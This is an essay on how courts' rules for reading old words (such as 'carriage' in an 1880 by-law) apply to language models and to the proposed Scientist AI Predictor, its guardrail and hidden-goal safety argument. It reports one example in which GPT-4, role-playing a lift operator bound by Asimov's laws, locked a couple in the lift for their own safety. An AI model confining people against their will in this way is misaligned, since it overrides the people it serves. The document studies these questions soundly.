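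In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested how models judge cases by asking 26 models and 500 people for amounts, such as the reasonable number of weeks for a building project to run late or hours to leave a twelve-year-old home alone. For comparison, half the people gave the ideal amount instead. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less. They also tended to favour the government and companies, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people. A judge who used the models to find out how much the public disagrees would get a misleadingly narrow range. The study doesn't test whether the models have learned what "reasonable" means, because people who agree on the word's meaning can still disagree about how long a twelve-year-old can reasonably be left alone.

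Recent models do very well on questions of what the law is. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares models with human judges on legal problems and finds that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro "follow the law religiously", while the judges depart from it more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, followed it in 92 percent of cases. But this is no reason to trust the same models about ordinary usage. A model that had learned the California ruling thoroughly might even be less reliable about how Californians use "fish".

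### The English of 1880 in a model of today

*Snell* concerned a policy from 2017, so the date hardly mattered. Newsom noted that it would matter for words from 1787 or 1868, and asked engineers for a way to limit a query to a particular period. He also wondered whether models might reflect only the usage of the internet age. Mirac Suzgun gave a talk on this "temporal mismatch problem" at a conference listed by Stanford Law School.

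Newsom found a regional version of the problem when he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan" and got only the sled, although in parts of the American South the word also means a knitted cap. The answer omitted a less common sense, and a model can omit old senses in the same way. If *w*ₜ is the share of a word's training examples that come from period *t*, and *p*ₜ is the frequency of some sense in that period, a model that ignores dates will give that sense a probability of about Σ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ. Suppose 2 percent of the examples of "carriage" come from around 1880 and 90 percent of those mean a road vehicle, while only 10 percent of the later examples do. The model would give the road-vehicle sense a probability of about 12 percent, when the right figure for the by-law is 90 percent.

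If a question mentions 1880, a model may rely more on what it learned from texts of that time. But its training data also includes what later writers said about those texts. A current model has very probably been trained on *New Prime*, which interpreted "contract of employment" as used in 1925, and on both *Heller* and its critics, who discuss "bear arms." If the model's answer matches the Supreme Court's, it may only be repeating the Court's opinion.

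### Models trained only on old texts

One remedy is to train a model from scratch using only text written up to a chosen date. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues built a series of such models in *Time Machine GPT*, with training data that contained neither later facts nor later changes in language. The usual alternative is to train a general model further on texts from the period. This takes less computation, but the model keeps what it has already learned about later times.

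Training a model from scratch on historical text seems to be worth the effort. Enrique Manjavacas and Lauren Fonteyn reported in 2022 that a model trained only on English from 1450 to 1950 was generally better with historical text than a modern model adapted to it, including at identifying which sense a word had in a sentence. In 2025 Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens found that showing a current model samples of old prose did not make it write in the style of the period. Further training produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

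Style and sense labels are easier to test than disputed meanings. A closer test for lawyers would be to hold back some dated documents and see whether the model can predict the words their authors chose. For *New Prime*, the documents would be descriptions of a contractor's agreement from before 1925, and the test would measure how much probability the model gave to "contract of employment". Unlike a corpus search, a model can estimate how likely a phrase is in a setting where no surviving text uses it. But as with the missing aeroplanes, a low probability might mean only that writers preferred another term.

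Keeping later English out of a model trained on old texts is difficult. Old books survive in modern editions with new introductions and notes, and libraries often record the date of a reprint instead of the original. A model that has only learned to continue old texts doesn't answer questions reliably, so developers train it further on sample questions and answers. If people write those samples today, the model also learns from present-day English.

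The archives are also small. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models Newsom mentions, trained on at least 400 billion words. Brigham Young University's corpus of founding-era American English has well under 200 million, less than a two-thousandth as many. Adding British texts would help, but *Corpus Enigmas and Contradictory Linguistics* points out that some judges object to using foreign sources to interpret American law. The specialists in computer analysis of text who wrote the paper also warn that such collections may record the usage of an elite rather than the ordinary public, and that results are sensitive to how one builds the model. They expect machine learning to make these problems worse.

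A corpus search at least lets readers see when the evidence is thin. Judge Mizelle's readers could work out how few of her examples used "sanitation" in the wider sense and read them. A language model trained on the same texts would give a fluent answer or a precise-looking probability whether those texts contained 25 examples or 25,000.

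## Applying the courts' rules to questions put to an AI world model

Some researchers want to build an AI system whose probabilities would show when the evidence behind them is thin. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, called the Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the system, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. That number is supposed to be the probability of rain, whereas a chatbot's probabilities are for which word comes next.

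The design is still mostly a proposal. The paper contains proofs about an idealised version, but for some components, including the one that prepares the training text, it only lists what they must do.

### Facts and records of what people said

Each statement *s* in the design names a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The statement must describe something definite about the world. "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" qualifies, but "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" do not. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, the Predictor returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), which approximates the probability that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign to *y* after starting from a broad prior and taking account of all the training data.

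Much of what people write is false or doubtful, so the designers want to sort text before the Predictor learns from it. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a particular place and time. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true because the society did state this, but whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate variable, which the Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence. Whenever a record contains a claim, a component called the Explainer must add the variable for whether the claim is true, so that training continues to cover whether people were right as well as what they tend to say.

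A careful historian treats an old newspaper the same way. The historian can easily establish that the paper reported an empty bridge in May 1880, but has to do more work to find out whether the bridge was empty.

The Predictor also has to interpret the statement correctly. Bengio and colleagues say that a Predictor has *semantic coverage* if it "does not confidently exclude the intended reading", unless the data logically rule that reading out. Any remaining doubt about the meaning must make the probability less certain. A Predictor would fail this condition if it treated the "carriage" in the 1880 by-law as certainly a railway coach, and would pass if it gave the road vehicle a reasonable probability. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computation will produce semantic coverage, citing how well existing language models handle language, and they say that developers should test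 this assumption.

### One string of words for the fact and the claim

In this design, the same string of words names both a fact and the content of any claim people made in those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to keep meanings stable, because a statement has to fit with its paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with measurements, across many authors and periods. A model that gave the statement an odd private meaning would explain those records badly.

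That is a reasonable defence against a meaning that only the model has. It works less well when the speakers themselves have changed what they mean. Suppose a newspaper of 1880 reports that forty carriages crossed the bridge on market day, and a railway historian writes in 1980 that no carriage ever crossed it. Both are right, because the newspaper means horse-drawn vehicles and the historian means railway coaches. But if "carriage" has only one meaning, the two statements contradict each other, and the pressure towards consistency, which was meant to keep the meaning in place, forces the Predictor to treat one truthful writer as mistaken or dishonest.

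The Predictor could avoid this by learning that the word has two senses, if it has enough old text. Under the suggested prior, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability. Suppose, for illustration, that describing the older sense takes 100 extra bits, and that including it makes each old record four times as probable, a gain of 2 bits per record. With 50 old records, the two theories would be equally probable. With only 40, the Predictor would favour the single-sense theory by 2²⁰, or about a million to one, and would confidently misread the by-law. A system that had already learned that words often change meaning would need fewer extra bits for each new case, so it might manage with much less text.

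In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) acknowledged a related risk. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said that the meaning of a variable might drift into something else, and that he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. He was talking about changes inside the model, not in how people speak. His remedy was to test whether the variables have the meanings a normal language model would assign them.

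Bengio's test is a poor measure for old words. A Predictor would pass it by matching a normal language model, and normal language models have trouble with old senses too. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus with a model's attempt to supply its entries. Under the heading for right-handedness, Roget had words such as "dexter", "dextral" and "starboard". The model produced "dexterity", "deftness" and "nimble", which belong to a sense the heading did not have in 1911. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful words through time, does not rely on a model alone to classify words, partly because models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been an insult.

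How much this matters depends on the use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, explains that the safety argument concerns hidden goals in the Predictor and does not cover isolated mistakes made without such goals. Bengio and colleagues add that any remaining drift in meaning is dangerous only if the errors are coordinated towards some harm. Misreadings of old words would lean towards present-day usage, but nothing pushes them towards a particular disaster, so they mainly threaten accuracy.

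### A test that changes only the date

Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests of whether the Predictor understands its statements. Developers could compare "X is true" with "someone said X", check that paraphrases and translations get the same probability, look for contradictions, and try subjects with few established facts in the training data. None of these tests changes only the date, so a Predictor could pass them all even if it consistently interpreted, paraphrased and translated every "carriage" as a railway coach.

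The missing test would be easy to write. This is an inference from the legal cases and not something in the paper. A developer would give the Predictor the same short record twice, dated 1880 and 1980, and then ask about it in words that have not changed:

| Record | Question | Should the date change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "The carriage in the station yard was damaged" | Was the damaged thing a railway coach? | Yes, because "carriage" changed its sense |
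| "The barrel in the station yard was damaged" | Was the damaged thing a container? | No |
| "The barrel held cleaning solvent", naming the solvent from the bridge | Did the barrel hold something poisonous? | No, because only knowledge changed |

The last two rows matter as much as the first. Without them, a Predictor could do well by giving a different answer whenever the date was old. The station yard setting matters too, because both kinds of carriage turn up there, so the Predictor can't infer the answer from the location alone.

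Measurements of how word meanings have drifted could help in choosing which words to test. *AETAS* (2025), a study of changing words in legal history, found that "justice" and "transportation" were among the words that shifted most between the 1750s and the 1850s. Judges once sentenced convicts to transportation, meaning deportation to a colony, so "The judge favoured transportation" would make a good test sentence.

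A test like this has to separate misread words from mistaken facts, which is difficult with real archives. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) reports that six language models read descriptions of weather in old German texts as too warm, by an amount that varied by era. Removing clues to the date did not eliminate the error. The paper leaves open whether weather words had changed over the five centuries, so that a "severe frost" in 1550 was colder than one in 1950. The models partly misunderstood the language if the words had changed, and were wrong about the weather if they had not, but the temperature error looks the same in both cases.

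### What each legal rule would become

Five of the courts' rules have a plausible counterpart in a world model. Bengio and colleagues' design already includes parts of them, and the rest is inference from the cases.

| Legal rule | Form in a world model | Already in the design | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whose usage counts, and from when | A tag for community and date | Source and date on each communication act | The same tag on the sense of a word |
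| Keep the sense and let the extension change | The old condition with current facts | Judging claims by all the evidence | Holding the old sense fixed while doing so |
| Reference canon | A mark for frozen or moving references | Nothing specific | All of it |
| Find the standard behind a value word | A named standard for each value term | Recording opinions as communication acts | Splitting one value word into several questions |
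| Precedent | A dated log of readings | Dated records of claims | Logging the system's own readings |

**Community and date.** "A tomato is a vegetable" was true for a customs officer in 1886 but false for a botanist. Bengio and colleagues note that adding context can often turn an invalid statement into a valid one. Without context, the tomato sentence could count as invalid in their sense because it does not describe anything definite. The software that prepares the data could rewrite it as "A tomato is a vegetable, as New York grocers used the word in 1886". Each string would still name one variable, so the mathematics would not have to change.

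The drawback is the vast number of tags, most with little text behind them. Since most words mean the same to grocers and botanists, or in 1880 and 1890, a system could share what it learns across tags and separate them only where usage differs. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) notes that a single model may blur the differences between periods, while models trained separately on each period are hard to compare. It calls temporal markers and the tracking of clusters of senses underused but promising.

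A record would sometimes need two dates, one for when its wording was written and one for when it was issued. If the town council reissued its 1880 by-law in 1980 without discussing the wording, "carriage" should keep its 1880 sense. When a user asks a question without giving a date, the words should normally have their present-day sense, except for any the user is quoting.

**Old sense, current facts.** Once a statement has a tag, the calculation has two parts. If *r* stands for a possible reading, then

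*P*(true) = Σ *P*(*r* | words and tag) × *P*(*r* holds | all the evidence).

The first factor depends on how people used the words at the time, and the second on everything people have learned since. For the solvent on the bridge, the system should take "poisonous" as the council meant it and then use the later chemistry to decide whether the solvent is poisonous. Someone who wants to know what people believed in 1880 can instead ask, for example, whether a chemist of that year would have called the solvent poisonous. The design already separates questions about facts from questions about what somebody would say.

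Bengio and colleagues also require that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. The chemistry that makes the solvent dangerous meets this requirement, because it operated long before anyone noticed the danger. Habits of speech change more, but they can also meet it if the mechanism that links words to meanings takes the date as an input.

Dates don't solve the level-of-generality problem. In the English of 1975, "newspaper" could mean either "printed sheets of news" or "regular written publication". A world model should keep both readings and give each a weight. The court broke the tie by reading tax exemptions strictly, but a world model should not borrow that rule, because it isn't evidence of what people meant.

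**Frozen and moving references.** In *Jam*, "the same immunity" as foreign governments meant complete immunity in 1945 and much less by 2019. A system that stored only "the corporation has complete immunity" would have ended up with an outdated answer. It should store the comparison to foreign governments and look up their immunity on the date the user asks about. When a statute refers to another provision by name, the system should by default use the version in force when the statute was enacted if the statute is American, and the version as since amended if it is British.

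The judges in the San Juan case presumed that generic words in a text with no end date can change meaning. This presumption should not be applied to questions put to an AI world model, because it would turn the bridge by-law into a rule about trains.

**Value terms.** Bengio and colleagues would record that a named person said "torture is wrong", a claim that is true or false regardless of one's views on ethics. They do not promise that the system would converge on moral truth, and they claim accuracy only for statements with a definite truth value. LawZero explains that the Predictor can estimate how likely an act is to violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

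A question about whether a punishment is "cruel" should name a standard, because the user might mean what offended Americans in 1791, what offends them now, or what a stated principle forbids. The first two are questions about public opinion, and the third at least gives the system a text to apply. Ronald Dworkin took the question to be whether the punishment really is cruel, and that may not have an answer the system can learn. Naming a standard also doesn't show that it is the right one. Even with perfect opinion polls of the islanders and of other Europeans, the judges in *Tyrer* would still have had to decide whose view of birching to apply.

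The problem also affects the system's safety rules, which have to describe in words the harmful events that the system should help to avoid. If the designers write "serious injury to the public" in 2026 and the system is still running in 2050, someone will have to know whether the phrase's meaning changes with later opinion about what counts as an injury. Unlike the councillors of 1880, the designers can specify this when they write the rule.

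The statement "In 2003 the Seventh Circuit held that Title VII does not cover sexual orientation" stayed true after the court reversed its position, because it gives the date of the holding. A world model could keep a dated log of its own readings in the same way, noting the words, the date, the sense it used and the evidence for that sense. To correct a reading, it would add an entry and keep the old one, so that users could find the earlier answers that depended on the mistake.

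The log would have to sit outside the Predictor, which keeps no memory between questions. The log should enter any later training data only as a record of how the system once read a word. If it entered as fact, the system would be treating its own earlier reading as evidence of what the word means. Nothing in the log should bind later answers the way precedent often binds judges. Appeals courts can follow a mistaken reading for decades, and there is no reason for a predictor to do the same.

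### Two readings behind one probability

Suppose a user asks whether the load that stopped on the bridge in 1880, an open cart of ladies' underclothes, was "unseemly". The system gives a weight of 0.8 to the reading "by the standards of 1880" and 0.2 to "by today's standards". On the first reading, the statement has a 0.95 probability of being true. On the second, it has 0.10. All four numbers are invented. The overall probability is

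0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

This is the right number for a bet on whether the user's statement is true in the sense he meant. It also satisfies the definition of semantic coverage, because the system has not ruled out either reading. But it doesn't answer either question he might have had in mind, because the answer is close to yes by the standards of 1880 and close to no by today's.

The system might also give 0.78 to a clear statement, such as "the cart weighed more than half a ton", because the records are incomplete. More records would help with the cart's weight but would do little for the underclothes, where asking the user one question would help a great deal. A true-or-false variable with probability 0.78 has a variance of 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172. For the underclothes, the choice of reading accounts for 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.10)², or about 0.116, of that variance, so about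 two-thirds of the uncertainty is over what the user meant.

The weights also affect the answer more than they appear to. If the system had learned them mostly from modern text and reversed them, the answer would fall to 0.27, even though it had learned the same things about the cart and public taste.

A better output would give the 0.78 along with both conditional answers and their weights. The design allows this because the Predictor can reach an answer by averaging over statements that the Explainer proposes, and the system can show those statements to the user. The possible readings of a question could serve as such statements, though Bengio and colleagues do not suggest this.

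Semantic canons could help to set the weights. A judge who reads a word in light of the words around it is treating them as evidence of its meaning. Suppose the user's next sentence mentions what the councillors' wives thought of the load, and he is five times as likely to write such a sentence if he has the standards of 1880 in mind. The odds that he has them in mind then rise from 4:1 to 20:1, and the overall probability rises to about 0.91. A rule like lenity can't be used this way, because the fact that a defendant would go to prison under one reading is not evidence that the legislature meant the other.

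Rules of that kind may still have a use in the guardrail, the part of the system that decides whether to release an answer. The surrounding software first uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system outputs "noprediction". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper from Bengio's group, explains that the system could reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some plausible readings of a safety rule. Suppose the risk is 1 percent on a reading with weight 0.8, and 40 percent on one with weight 0.2. The weighted average is 8.8 percent, and a strict guardrail would block the action.

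In this case averaging protects against harm, because the dangerous reading raises the average. Like lenity, the guardrail resolves doubt in one direction because mistakes in the other direction are worse. Before the current design, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposed representing the ambiguity of natural language as a distribution over formal interpretations. But averaging doesn't protect against a dangerous reading the system has never learned, because that reading adds nothing to the average.

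### Legal canons given to language models

Other researchers have tried canons on existing AI models. Some developers use written principles to train chatbots, but models can read the same principle in different ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. In one example, GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When told of a deadly virus outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their own safety.

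The researchers turned 56 principles from a list published by the AI company Anthropic into rules such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". They then asked five models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with these rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of judges who give a particular verdict and the sum is over the verdicts. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. An 11 to 1 split has an entropy of about 0.41.

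In the first experiment, five models judged 5,000 conversations under the five rules on which unguided models had disagreed most. They judged them once without guidance and once under each of twelve instructions modelled on legal methods, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. Disagreement was at or near its highest without guidance. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with one about wanting solely to benefit humanity. Because the rules were chosen for high disagreement, the instructions had more room to help than they would with a typical rule.

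In the second experiment, they reworded rules instead. A single model judged the conversations under all twelve instructions, as a stand-in for twelve interpreters, while another model searched for wordings on which the twelve would agree. These are the results for 5,000 conversations that the search had not used:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
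| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, family, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
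| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions range from 72 to 95 percent. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the revisions in the table. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. For example, a chatbot's pancake recipe clearly meets the new rule against promoting torture, but it's debatable whether it met the old rule, which required opposing torture. Some of the agreement probably came from making the rules easier to satisfy. He and colleagues accept that revision can shift a rule's meaning, and that more consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended.

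Agreement among judges is the wrong target for a world model. If every judge misreads "carriage" as a railway coach, the entropy is zero but the answer is wrong. Instructing the Predictor to read everything narrowly could also make it exclude the reading a user intended, which would violate semantic coverage. Rewording is more promising for the guardrail's description of harm, because the people who wrote it can still approve a clearer version, unlike those who wrote a newspaper in 1880.

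### Reasons that apply only to courts

Some of the best arguments for reading laws in their original sense concern who holds power. In *New Prime*, the Supreme Court worried that judges who gave old words new meanings would be amending statutes without Congress. A world model that misreads the 1925 Act gets the English wrong without changing the law. Solum's reason for using the older sense still applies, though: the writer of the thirteenth-century letter could only use the language of the time. The dispute over whether dead founders should bind the living doesn't arise for a world model either, because estimating what a text meant doesn't oblige anyone to obey it.

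Courts also protect people who relied on the law as it stood. Lawyers may have drafted thousands of contracts around an old reading, so a judge can reasonably hesitate to overturn it even if she thinks it was wrong. A predictor, however, should correct its probability as soon as the evidence changes, because keeping the wrong number would mislead later users. Users who relied on the earlier figure need a notice of the correction, which the dated log would make possible.

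Courts also have a duty to decide, so the justices in *Nix* had to put tomatoes in one class or the other. Courts use burdens of proof to keep such choices manageable, so a merchant who fell just short of proving a special trade meaning got nothing. A world model doesn't need this threshold. If the evidence suggests that a third of traders used a word in a special sense, the model can give that sense a weight of about a third when interpreting a record by an unknown trader.

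These differences shrink when someone acts on the answer. The guardrail must either release a prediction or withhold it, so its designers need a threshold, much as a court needs a burden of proof. Officials who used a world model to apply the law would face all of the court's constraints. For example, a tax office might learn that English usage in 1975 fits two senses of "newspaper" about equally well. The office would still have to decide whether to tax the tablet edition, and the publisher would be entitled to a better reason than a probability of 0.5.
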